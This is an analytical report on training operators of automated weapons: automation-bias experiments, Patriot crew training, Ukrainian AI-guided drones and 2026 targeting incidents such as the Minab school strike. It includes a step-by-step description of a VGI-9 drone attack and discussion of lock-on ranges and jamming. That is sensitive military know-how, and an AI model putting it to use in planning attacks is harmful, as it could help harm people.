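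A small change to the aircraft survey would help separate the two kinds of knowledge. The researchers could have the algorithm make most of its mistakes on one wing shape and tell a random half of respondents which one. If those respondents rejected more of its bad advice without rejecting more of its good advice, the difference would be due to knowing the system. The researchers could then check whether people who knew more about AI in general made better use of the warning.

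## Tests of training methods

A psychology laboratory at the Berlin Institute of Technology has run experiments in which some trainees watched a machine fail before they had to depend on it. This gave them a chance to learn about a particular machine's mistakes, which respondents to the aircraft surveys did not have. The machine controlled the air in a simulated spacecraft rather than firing missiles, but the trainees' job was still supervisory control.

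### Letting trainees see failures

In the Berlin task, automatic subsystems keep oxygen, pressure and temperature within limits. When something breaks, a software aid raises an alarm, names the fault and recommends a repair. The operator can check the diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and a graph of the last four minutes, but has to click for each reading, which disappears after ten seconds. The operator also has to do two minor tasks at the same time.

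The laboratory's first experiment on training had 24 participants. Some practised with an aid that gave false diagnoses, while the others practised with a faultless aid and were told only that it might fail. In the test, the trainees who had seen false diagnoses checked new diagnoses more thoroughly, although the training did not eliminate careless checking. They did not look at the readings more often when the aid was giving no diagnosis. Participants who accepted a false diagnosis in the test tended to be those who checked least.

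Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), describe that result and a second experiment with the opposite kind of failure. They recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one who ignored the instructions. The students spent a four-hour session learning to find and repair faults by hand. On another day they were warned that the aid could fail, then practised with it for an hour. For about half of them, the aid raised no alarm for two of the ten practice faults, and the experimenter told them which faults they had caught.

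The test lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth faults and gave a false diagnosis of the last one.

| | Warned only | Warned and saw missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Readings requested per minute while the aid was quiet | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the false diagnosis | about three quarters | about three quarters |

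Going by the percentages, eight of ten trainees in one group overlooked the first missed fault, compared with two of eleven in the other. The effect is large even for such a small study. The difference had almost disappeared by the second miss, probably because the first had taught the worse-performing group the same lesson as the training. The training therefore mainly helped trainees with the first failure, which is still valuable for a missile crew because even a first failure may kill somebody.

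The benefit was also narrow. Seeing missed alarms made trainees watch for them, but it did not make them check diagnoses more carefully or reject the false one more often. In research on warning systems, reliance means taking no precautions because there is no warning, and compliance means acting on a warning. The Patriot crews of 2003 made errors of compliance, because they fired in response to incorrect symbols. Judging by the Berlin evidence, practising with missiles that the radar failed to show would not have prepared them to avoid those errors.

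Bahner and colleagues see this narrowness as partly good, because the trainees learned which function was unreliable without coming to distrust the whole machine, as calibrated reliance requires. But it also means trainers need to show failures of every function, and they can only show the failures they know about.

The finding that training made no difference to false diagnoses is less certain than the finding about missed alarms. Each group had only 11 or 12 people, so the experiment would usually have failed to detect a fall from, say, 75% to 50% in the share who followed the false diagnosis. The test also took place on the same day as the practice, so it does not show how long the benefit lasts. And the aid missed a fifth of the practice faults, whereas a reliable weapon fails so rarely that trainees may never see a failure unless an instructor adds one to the scenario.

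More checking would not have prevented every error. About four in five people who followed the false diagnosis had skipped some of the relevant readings. The others had checked every reading needed to show that the aid was wrong, and followed it anyway. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, suggest that some people discount readings that contradict the aid, while others look at them without taking them in. A Patriot course that taught crews to call up a target's speed would help neither group unless it also taught what speed to expect and what to do if the figure looked wrong.

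### Stating how reliable the machine is

Telling operators how often a machine is right takes one sentence, which is quicker than showing them its failures in a simulator. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, tested this approach with a simulated version of an aid for soldiers. The aid works like identification friend or foe (IFF) and labels a target "unknown" if it does not reply.

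The experimenters varied the aid's reliability and told half of the 24 participants what it was. These participants adjusted their readiness to shoot more appropriately than the others as the reliability changed.

This is useful, but it does not make operators better at spotting the aid's mistakes. A soldier who learns that "unknown" nearly always means an enemy should shoot more readily, and one who learns that it often means a friend should hold back, but neither learns which of two unknown targets is the friend. A reliability figure can correct an operator who is generally too trusting or too suspicious, but it does not show what the errors look like.

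The figure also has to fit the situation. A figure from the manufacturer's tests would have misled the crew of USS Gettysburg that night, because the ship's own IFF was failing.

A vague warning seems much less effective than a figure or a demonstration. All the students in the second Berlin experiment heard that the aid could fail, and most of those who heard only this still overlooked the first fault the aid missed.

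In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023), Mozannar and colleagues used software to search for types of case in which people relied on an AI too much or too little, and to describe each type in plain language. People then practised on examples and received feedback. The training made them about 5% more accurate at deciding, with an AI's help, whether blurred street images contained a traffic light. It was less effective when people answered test questions with help from a chatbot.

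Some participants received no training but, as they worked, saw recommendations about when to trust the AI. They were slower and less accurate than people without the recommendations. If the same is true of weapons, a reliability warning on an operator's screen may be a poor substitute for teaching the operator what the warning means.

### The Army laboratory's attempt to change Patriot training

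After the Patriot shootdowns, Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory spent three years trying to turn its findings into better training. The team started without a proven method. In *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) listed six unresolved problems, including how to train for unreliable automation, how to train crews as teams, and how long training should take.

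*Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* (Hawley and Mares, 2007) sets out a practical method for battalion commanders and their training officers. Crews would first learn to handle ordinary air battles, in which things are what they appear to be, and only then move on to ambiguous situations that their drills did not cover. Experts told the laboratory that the Army's usual certificate of readiness, Table VIII, amounted to a "learners permit" for the first stage.

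Most of the learning would take place in simulated battles. Trainers would first list the decisions that operators must be able to make, then script events that force them to make each one. They would set a standard for each performance, tell the crew promptly what it had done wrong and let it try again. Hawley and Mares warned that a scenario loses its value after about three uses with the same trainees, who start to recognise it and play to win.

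They also warned against simply recreating the 2003 accidents in the simulator, because the next surprise would probably be different. The aim was for crews to expect the software to be wrong occasionally and to know how to question its classifications, without distrusting everything it showed them. The narrow results in Berlin suggest that this is the hardest part. Showing crews many different failures might teach them a general habit of checking, or only how to recognize those particular failures.

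The emphasis on crews came partly from the Navy, which had studied training for more than ten years after the Vincennes accident. It concluded that Aegis operators needed to practise decisions outside their routine drills and that ships needed to train teams as well as individuals. On Vincennes, colleagues passed on one sailor's false altitude report without checking it, so training each of them separately might not have helped.

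The recommended training would take a long time. Hawley and Mares cite the cognitive scientist Donald Norman's rule of thumb that a novice needs at least 5,000 hours of practice, or about two years of full-time work, to become an entry-level expert at any complex activity. Those hours include both classroom instruction and practice on the job. Although the figure is not a measurement of missile crews, it suggests that a few extra simulator sessions would not be enough for an operator who is about to change jobs.

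### How the Army evaluated the changes

A large operational test of new Patriot software in 2006 did not show whether better-trained crews made fewer mistakes, because the test unit trained in much the old way. According to Hawley, the unit completed its training events, but individuals and crews did not reach their performance objectives. Trainers did not concentrate on air battles, used inadequate standards and gave poor feedback.

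During the test, crews again attacked friendly aircraft, often in circumstances similar to those of 2003. This is evidence against the existing training, but not much evidence for or against the laboratory's method, because the unit had not followed it.

The test was also supposed to evaluate a change in who decides to fire. The Army had added a Fire Coordination Center, similar in concept to the combat information centre on an Aegis cruiser, to the battalion's command post. If it worked, it would take over firing decisions from the two people in a battery's control station. The new centre might have given decision-makers a better picture of the air battle or taken too much time. The test could not settle this because the unit was so poorly prepared.

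The laboratory then demonstrated its approach in a working Patriot battalion, as described in *Reconfigurable tactical operations simulator (RTOS) operational demonstration in 5-52 Air Defense Artillery* (Hawley, 2007). Hawley called the demonstration "a tentative first step". A demonstration in one unit can show that a method is practical, but to show that it prevents errors, the Army would also have to train a comparable unit in the old way and then give both units the same unfamiliar scenarios.

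The Army adopted some of the content, such as practice on incidents like those of 2003, but not the method as a whole. According to Hawley, as of 2017 it had still not implemented the recommended new approaches and objectives for training operators and crews.

Part of the reason was that the Army's rule for fixing faults found in tests covered equipment but not training. When a test finds a fault in equipment, the manager responsible has to produce a "get well" plan before the Army releases the equipment, and an evaluator tracks the plan's progress. The evaluator of the 2006 test concluded that it had no authority to demand a plan from the commands that ran Patriot's schools and units. It could tell them about the problem, but they did not have to respond. Hawley adds that the formal request to release the software took little account of the human errors in the test.

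Hawley and colleagues identified three other obstacles in 2006: too little time in training and in the job, the poor quality of traditional training, and trainees' lack of motivation to become air defence professionals. Better scenarios could improve the quality of training and perhaps motivation, but they could not fix the lack of time.

### A computer course for Patriot crews

About a decade after the laboratory's first report, a different Army institute built a course with some of the same aims. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* (Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings, 2017) describes five modules in which trainees look at successive images of a radar screen and decide, for example, which threat to engage first, or whether to fix a fault or keep fighting. The software compares their choices and reasons with those of a panel of experienced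 Patriot operators. Later modules are harder and give less immediate feedback.

Twenty soldiers tried the course in a single session, spending an average of two hours and 13 minutes on the modules. Their average score fell from 76% in the easiest module to between 42% and 53% in the three hardest. These scores cannot show whether anybody learned, because the problems became harder during the course.

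Graves and colleagues instead asked the soldiers to rate their own skills in 11 areas before and after the course. Ratings rose by a statistically significant amount in six areas, including setting priorities and anticipating an aircraft's intentions. The average rating for dealing with wrongly classified tracks, the skill most relevant to the accidents of 2003, rose from 3.7 to 4.3 on a scale of 0 to 7, narrowly missing the threshold for significance.

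Even the six gains are weak evidence. The soldiers gave both the "before" and "after" ratings once they had finished the course, when they had an obvious reason to think they had improved. The cockpit studies also showed that people are poor judges of gaps in their own knowledge. There was no comparison group, and none of the gains would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for making 11 comparisons.

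The course also leaves out much of what an operator needs to know about Patriot. Its designers kept the material unclassified by not simulating the system's sensitive capabilities. This let them concentrate on decisions and distribute the course on a disk. But a soldier could agree with the experts in every module and still not learn which aircraft Patriot tends to mistake for missiles.

The background survey may be more informative than the results of the course. Six of the 20 soldiers said their earlier Patriot training had never or only occasionally required them to analyse information to counter a wrong classification. Eleven had been in their current job for six months or less. The sample is too small to represent the Army, but both answers fit Hawley's complaints.

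### Four methods compared

These studies cover four ways to teach operators how a machine behaves, but the evidence for each is uneven.

| Method | Does it catch more errors? | Does it reduce mistaken vetoes? | Does it last? | Does it work for failures not shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining the system's logic | Not reliably on its own. Berlin trainees learned to diagnose faults by hand, but most still followed a false diagnosis | No direct evidence | No direct evidence | Plausible but untested |
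| Stating its reliability | It makes caution more appropriate, but does not identify the errors | It could help people who are too cautious | Tested only in the short term | It gives no information about particular failures |
| Showing its failures | Yes, for the first missed alarm. Seeing false diagnoses also led to more checking of diagnoses | Not measured in the second Berlin experiment | Tested on the same day | Not between missed alarms and false diagnoses |
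| Practice with feedback | It improved accuracy in one AI task. Patriot soldiers only rated themselves | Possibly, since accuracy counts both kinds of error | No good evidence | Crews had trouble when Patriot tests went off script |

Explaining the system's logic has the least direct support, but leaving it out would be a mistake. An operator who understands why a descending aircraft can resemble a missile may recognise the problem in a situation no instructor has demonstrated. However, operators may not use the explanation under pressure, as with the pilots who understood the automatic throttle but forgot to disconnect it. This is a reason to follow an explanation immediately with a scenario that requires it.

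Showing trainees the system's failures is the training method with the best evidence for helping them catch its errors. However, the results reported for the second Berlin experiment do not include how often trainees rejected correct diagnoses, so they cannot show whether the training made trainees too suspicious.

An army could compare the methods fairly cheaply by randomly assigning operators to four courses of equal length. It would test the operators in the simulator right after the course and again three months later. The tests would include some system failures that none of the courses had shown. About 60 operators per course would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 75% to 50%. The total of 240 people is many more than in either Berlin experiment or the Patriot course, but no more than the number of West Point cadets who took the aircraft survey.

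### Train the operator or change the machine?

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, found that both experts and novices become complacent and that simple practice does not cure this. It also concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Manzey had co-written the Berlin studies, which found a benefit from training.

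The two positions differ less than they seem to. Seeing failures reduced errors in the second Berlin experiment but did not eliminate them, since two of the eleven trainees who had seen missed alarms still overlooked the next one. That reduction would be welcome in a factory where a missed alarm spoils a batch of paint, but an airliner needs a stronger safeguard because the consequences of an error are worse.

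Hawley became more pessimistic over 35 years of work on Patriot, and eventually doubted whether "adequately trained" meant anything for people supervising a nearly autonomous weapon. Hawley thinks it is often unreasonable to expect them to supervise it reliably. Training does little about the limits of human attention. A system that waits for an operator's consent before firing at an aircraft protects against error whether the operator is tired or alert.

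Changing the design does not remove the need for training. Manzey and colleagues compared aids that automated different amounts of the work. People had trouble returning to manual control only with the most automated aid, so giving the operator more to do could solve that problem. But complacency and automation bias appeared at every level of automation.

Better software can also make its remaining mistakes harder to catch. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 engagements a weapon recommends are wrong, and its operators stop 80% of those, so four get through. An update cuts the wrong recommendations to five, but the operators now see so few that they stop only 30%, and 3.5 get through on average. If they still stopped 80%, only one would. These figures are invented, but they show how an army could pay for a fourfold improvement in the software and gain very little from it if the operators lose their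 skill.

However well engineers design the weapon, someone still has to decide when to use it and in which mode. Even Hawley accepts that a nearly autonomous mode is needed against a mass missile attack, so commanders have to know when to use that mode and when crowded airspace makes it too dangerous.

It is better to train commanders to choose the weapon's mode than to train operators to make a last-second veto. A commander can often choose the mode hours before an attack, with time to consult the test reports and ask how many friendly aircraft will be overhead. The choice does not depend on anyone watching a quiet screen or absorbing a contradictory reading in ten seconds. Yet the Berlin, Wang and Mozannar experiments all tested people who were already using the machine, and the Patriot course trained crew members at the console. An experiment on commanders would test whether they choose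 the right mode before a battle when given the weapon's known faults and a forecast of the air traffic.

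## Short training for AI-guided drones in current wars

Hawley and Mares used a rule of thumb that an air defence operator needs about two years of practice to become an entry-level expert. In Ukraine, soldiers can reportedly learn to use an AI-guided drone in less than a day. Both estimates could be right, because the drone operator has the much narrower job of attacking one target at a time with one cheap aircraft.

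Most of these aircraft are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which operators fly by watching video from an onboard camera. The AI is usually terminal guidance, software that steers the drone over the last part of its flight, after the operator has chosen a target. Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians* gives the length of that last part as 100 to 1,000 metres.

### From take-off to impact

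Kateryna Bondar drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with drone makers for CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025). It describes an attack with VGI-9, one of the most widely used guidance systems:

1. The operator enters a PIN to enable targeting, then flies the drone by hand towards the target area.
2. The screen shows how badly jamming is affecting the radio link. If the link is failing, the operator can switch on a cruise control that holds the drone's altitude, speed and direction until it is through the jamming.
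3. The operator searches for a target and confirms it by eye, with the help of an enlarged picture in the corner of the screen.
4. The operator locks on, and the software takes over and dives at the selected point.
5. If the link still works, the operator can nudge the drone with the right-hand stick, for example towards a tank's thinnest armour. If the link fails, the drone carries on alone.

Some other products play a larger part in choosing targets. One, called ZIR, detects possible targets by itself and sorts them into types, including tanks, infantry and civilian cars. Its operator has to judge whether the software's labels are correct, as a Patriot operator does.

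An operator with a wrong mental model of the drone could make errors at several points in such an attack. The following examples are inferences from how the systems work, not documented accidents.

Tracking software follows a pattern in the picture, so if the chosen truck passes behind smoke or beside a similar truck, the lock may move to the wrong one. An operator who thinks the drone has recognised that particular truck has no reason to worry about this, but one who understands how the tracking works might wait until the two trucks separate.

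Small jammers around valuable targets typically reach 200 to 300 metres, so it makes sense to lock on early, from outside that range. But a vehicle 900 metres away fills only a ninth of the screen area it fills at 300 metres, and fog, darkness or cheap analogue video make it even harder to identify. An operator who has learned only that an early lock defeats jamming may lock on to something they can't identify.

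The operator may also be unable to abort. CSIS reports that current practice lets operators override autonomous functions, but an override needs a working link. At 100 km/h, a drone takes about 32 seconds to cover 900 metres, long enough for an ambulance to stop beside the target. An operator used to manual flying might make a mode error by pushing the stick hard to turn away when it now makes only small corrections.

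An instructor could explain all this in ten minutes. Remembering it under fire is harder.

### Half an hour to learn what?

CSIS reports that training on AI-guided drones now takes "as little as 30 minutes to one day". Its source for the shortest times is a conversation with a Ukrainian military drone instructor, and these times seem to cover only the autonomous functions. Drone schools also teach manual flying, which operators still need to get the drone near the target. Euromaidan Press left out this distinction in its headline, which said that the new drones "require just 30-min training".

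Other training times come from Matlack and Gill's report for the London School of Economics and from the Carnegie Endowment's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a study of what slows the military's adoption of autonomous drones.

| Time | What it covers | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes to one day | Autonomous functions of some Ukrainian drones | CSIS interviews, including one with an instructor |
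| 2 to 15 days | Six U.S. Marine Corps courses on small drones | Course lengths, reported by Carnegie |
| 3 weeks | A U.S. Army course on small drones | Course length, reported by Carnegie |
| 5 weeks | A first course for new Ukrainian operators, after 51 days of basic military training | Matlack and Gill's interview at a training centre |
| About 3 months | Time before a Ukrainian FPV operator is "minimally effective" | Soldiers' estimate, reported by Carnegie |
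| At least a year | U.S. Army operators of larger drones, including basic training | Carnegie |

British trainers also reportedly say it takes about 60 hours to train a competent operator of ordinary drones, but the origin of that figure is unclear. The 60 hours are for learning to fly, while the 30 minutes are apparently for learning an extra function, so comparing them does not show that AI has made training 120 times faster.

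There is still a good case for short courses. An FPV operator steers the drone by hand using video that can arrive two or three seconds late. In three seconds, a truck at 60 km/h moves 50 metres. Terminal guidance removes this delay from the final approach. It also keeps steering the drone when jamming cuts the link, which no amount of training would enable an operator to do.

Ukraine also has far fewer soldiers than Russia and little time to prepare them, but it still trains operators at length. According to the Carnegie Endowment, it trained more than 50,000 operators in 2025 and was recruiting more. One reason for the long training may be that AI-guided drones were still rare when CSIS collected its figures. In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, compared with nearly two million drones of all kinds.

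### Where the hit rates come from

CSIS also reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone attacks from about 10–20% to about 70–80%. Interviewees from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on these figures, which are informed estimates rather than counts of launches and hits. Some of the interviewees make drones or guidance systems. The Carnegie Endowment and Euromaidan Press repeat CSIS's figures without independently confirming them.

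CSIS describes the improvement as three to four times, which roughly fits a starting point of 20%. From 10%, it would be seven or eight times. Front-line operators gave CSIS separate figures for ordinary and highly skilled operators.

| | Drone flown by hand | Drone with autonomous navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Most FPV missions | 10–15% | No separate figure |
| Highly skilled operators | 30–50% | No separate figure |
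| Overall estimate | 10–20% | 70–80% |

The software's advantage over highly skilled operators is smaller, at about 1.4 to 2.7 times. Skill also appears to make a large difference when people fly by hand (left-hand column), though the best operators may also get better drones or easier targets. The gaps in the right-hand column matter more for the argument about short courses, because without those figures nobody can tell whether a guided drone works as well for a soldier with a day's training as for an expert.

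The two success rates may also be counted from different starting points. Suppose a unit launches 100 guided drones, loses 40 before they get close enough to lock on, and hits with 75% of the rest. Its 45 hits give a success rate of 75% counted from lock-on, but 45% counted from launch. The figure for manual flying seems to cover whole missions, but the starting point for guided drones is less clear. If it is lock-on, the comparison overstates how much the software helps.

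The early users of a scarce new system may also have been unusually skilled. An army with 10,000 guided drones has good reason to give them to its best units and save them for tanks and artillery, which are easier to hit than a person. CSIS adds that "success" means striking within a reasonable radius, not at an exact point.

### More hits, including on the wrong targets

A hit rate also doesn't measure whether the operator chose the right target. If an operator mistakes a friendly vehicle for an enemy one and the drone destroys it, the strike still counts as a hit because the guidance worked.

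Better guidance can even make choosing the wrong target more harmful, because most drones that operators flew by hand missed, whether or not the target was the right one. The table illustrates this with invented figures for 1,000 attacks. Operators choose the wrong target in 4% of attacks in the first two rows and in 8% in the last.

| | Wrong choices | Hits on enemy targets | Hits on wrong targets |
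|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, 15% hit | 40 | 144 | 6 |
| Guided, 75% hit | 40 | 720 | 30 |
| Guided, 75% hit, less careful operators | 80 | 690 | 60 |

In both of the first two rows, there are 24 correct hits for each wrong one. An army that used the better guidance to destroy the same number of enemy vehicles with a fifth of the drones would cause no more accidents than before. If it launched as many drones as before, it would cause five times as many accidents.

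The last two rows have the same hit rate, but the less careful operators strike twice as many wrong targets. An army that tracked only hits would not notice this difference, so nobody could tell from figures like CSIS's whether shorter training made operators less careful in this way.

No published study seems to have compared different training on the same drone. An army could run one by training one group for a day and another for five weeks, then having both fly the same guided drone in a simulator with decoys, friendly vehicles and civilian cars among the targets. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in wrong choices from 4% to 8%, it would need about 550 simulated attacks per group, or more if each trainee made several. The simulator should also cut the link and move the target lock in some attacks, or the test would cover only the easy part of the job.

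### Learning a drone that changes within months

In *Teaching the humans in the loop* (2026), Matlack and Gill describe Ukraine's drone training, based on interviews conducted there in the third quarter of 2025. They write that a drone will be vulnerable to new jamming and other countermeasures within six months of being built. According to CSIS, engineers keep retraining target-recognition software as the enemy changes its decoys and camouflage. Each new version may make different mistakes, which operators then have to learn to recognize.

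This is a good reason for short courses, but mainly for people who can already fly drones. A half-day course on the latest guidance software would suit an experienced operator well, but a beginner would have no earlier version to compare the software with and would finish with little idea of what normal behaviour looks like.

After basic training and about five weeks at a drone centre, new Ukrainian operators usually learn their unit's own methods, which takes another three or four weeks in the Azov Corps. They then shadow experienced crews at the front, which the interviewee in charge of this stage considered the most important part. There, beginners can see how the drones behave under real jamming, alongside someone who knows when to distrust the screen.

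Instructors also have to keep learning. At one centre, they practise with experienced operators for two or three days a month and can choose about 30% of the curriculum. The best manufacturers run round-the-clock helplines, sort the problems crews report and pass them to their designers and trainers. Patriot crews in 2003 had no dependable way to get problems to designers and trainers.

These arrangements are sensible, but the evidence that they prevent errors is weak. Matlack and Gill interviewed anonymous training providers and argue for spending more on the training. They describe the content of the courses but don't report how often graduates attack the wrong target. They also acknowledge frequent complaints about the length and quality of Ukraine's basic training.

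They report that up to 80% of a mission's success depends on the operator's skill. They call this a common estimate in their interviews, but the interview they cite for it was with someone from a drone manufacturer. A manufacturer would know a lot about failed missions, but also has an interest in blaming them on the operator. The Carnegie Endowment attributes a similar figure, "at least 80 percent", to an analyst.

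It is unclear what "80% of success" means. Differences in skill might explain most of the differences in results in a unit where every operator has the same drone, but they would explain none in a unit where every operator is equally skilled. The estimate therefore can't show how much a longer course would help, and it does not contradict CSIS's claim that better software makes skill less important.

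The Carnegie Endowment reports that Ukraine can approve a new unmanned system in as little as two weeks, and quotes a soldier as saying of failures, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." This crude method works when a drone crashes or misses, because the crew can see the problem, but it works less well when a drone hits the wrong vehicle, which may look like a success on the operator's screen.

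American units have sometimes received new systems with too little guidance. The Carnegie Endowment reports that the Pentagon's Replicator programme, which bought drones in bulk, came with no new doctrine for using them. In 2024, during the fighting with the Houthis, a warship's captain delayed installing an AI-based update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. The delay may have been algorithm aversion or good judgment. Nobody had taught the crew to use the update, so caution was reasonable, but they also went without any help the update might have given.

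Operators may also hear less about faults in future. In May 2025, the Pentagon ordered cuts of nearly 74% to the staff and 80% to the budget of its operational testing office, which had warned about Patriot training.

### The US Army's trials

*How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (Oliverio, 2026) describes an Army trial at Fort Bragg in August 2026. Soldiers planned routes for small Bumblebee V2 drones and operated them in an obstacle-breaching exercise. The trial also included autonomous trucks, drone swarms, mine detection, and an anti-drone turret that needed a person's authorisation to fire. Soldiers and companies collected feedback for later versions.

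In another breaching exercise, ground robots got stuck on rough terrain. An officer told Breaking Defense (2026) that the robots needed to be more robust, but also that "we just have to practice how we drive them". Both could be true. Finding out how much each mattered would require a trial with experienced and new drivers on the same ground.

Engineers at Fort Hood have also trained with autonomous vehicles. In the U.S. Army's *Innovating warfighting*, one of their leaders argues that soldiers who have never used a tool "won't be effective with it", however good the tool is. The Army has started to treat learning new equipment as a skill in itself. *Small Unit Leader's Guide for Training and Winning with New Technology* (Bonnell and Perez, 2026) is a graphic novel that advises junior leaders on this skill.

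These exercises are worthwhile because they give soldiers practice before they need it. But the Army does not seem to have published results comparing soldiers with different amounts of training, so the trials can't yet establish how long a course should be.

ARI, an advocacy group, argues in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that the focus on operators is misplaced. It calls brittleness and opacity "upstream design problems, not operator problems" and says that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in use. This is at least partly right for terminal guidance. Training can't help an operator abort an attack if the drone has no abort command, but an engineer could make the drone break off when the lock jumps. The operator would still have to choose the right target. ARI also wants suppliers to document known failures before they win a contract, which would give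 trainers specific examples to teach.

### The Minab school strike

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 involved AI on a much larger scale. American forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that helps staff find and process targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Maven's users are mostly analysts and planners, but like weapon operators, they have to decide whether to accept the software's recommendations.

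On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. It also reports Bloomberg's finding that Maven had recommended the site as a target.

No published inquiry from the war, including those into the Minab school strike, appears to attribute an error to users' unfamiliarity with AI. The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The Pentagon had not published the investigation as of 23 October, and the role of AI was unresolved.

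Most of what is known about the Pentagon's findings comes from a Bloomberg investigation, which cited officials involved in the unreleased review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter article hostile to the Trump administration, summarises the investigation. Despite the headline, overreliance on AI was only one of four contributing causes, along with flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery and staffing cuts.

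Overreliance may or may not involve unfamiliarity with the system. If analysts did not know that Maven could recommend a site based on old imagery, they misunderstood the system, and better training might have helped. If they knew this but had no newer imagery, or nobody free to look for it, the cause was outdated intelligence or too few staff. Investigators would need to find out how old the analysts thought the data was and whether the screen showed its age.

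Another possible cause is the pace of the work, which would be a problem for experts too. The Carnegie Endowment cites an intelligence official who said that AI had raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 5,000. At ten minutes each, checking 5,000 targets would take 833 hours, or about 70 people working 12-hour shifts. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI largely worked as programmed and that the people behind it may have been unable to keep up.

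Since the strike, Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. A second AI check could catch some errors, but not if it relies on the same outdated imagery as the first. It also gives analysts another system whose mistakes they need to learn to recognize.

### The F-15s over Kuwait

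On 2 March, the third day of the war, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters by mistake. All six airmen survived. U.S. Central Command initially blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses", which sounded like a repeat of the 2003 Patriot accidents.

A day later, people familiar with the incident told Air & Space Forces Magazine that they suspected the pilot of at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 of shooting down the US F-15s, and that missiles from the ground were no longer the leading theory (*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*). Central Command would not comment while it investigated. CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* also treats the incident as Kuwaiti friendly fire.

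If the press accounts are right, the accident provides little evidence about how people supervise automated air defence. A fighter pilot can challenge another aircraft by IFF and, if there is no reply, fly closer and look at it. A former Air Force pilot told the magazine that an F-15E is hard to mistake for an Iranian aircraft. It was unclear whether the F-15Es had their IFF switched on. Kuwaiti forces were also under strain, because an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in the country the day before.

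Another friendly-fire loss followed on 4 December, when an American F-16 crashed near the Strait of Hormuz. Central Command's preliminary finding was that another American aircraft had targeted it by mistake, after Iranian drone and missile threats in the area (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). The pilot ejected and survived. The full investigation has not yet established why the other crew misidentified the F-16 or whether automation played any part.
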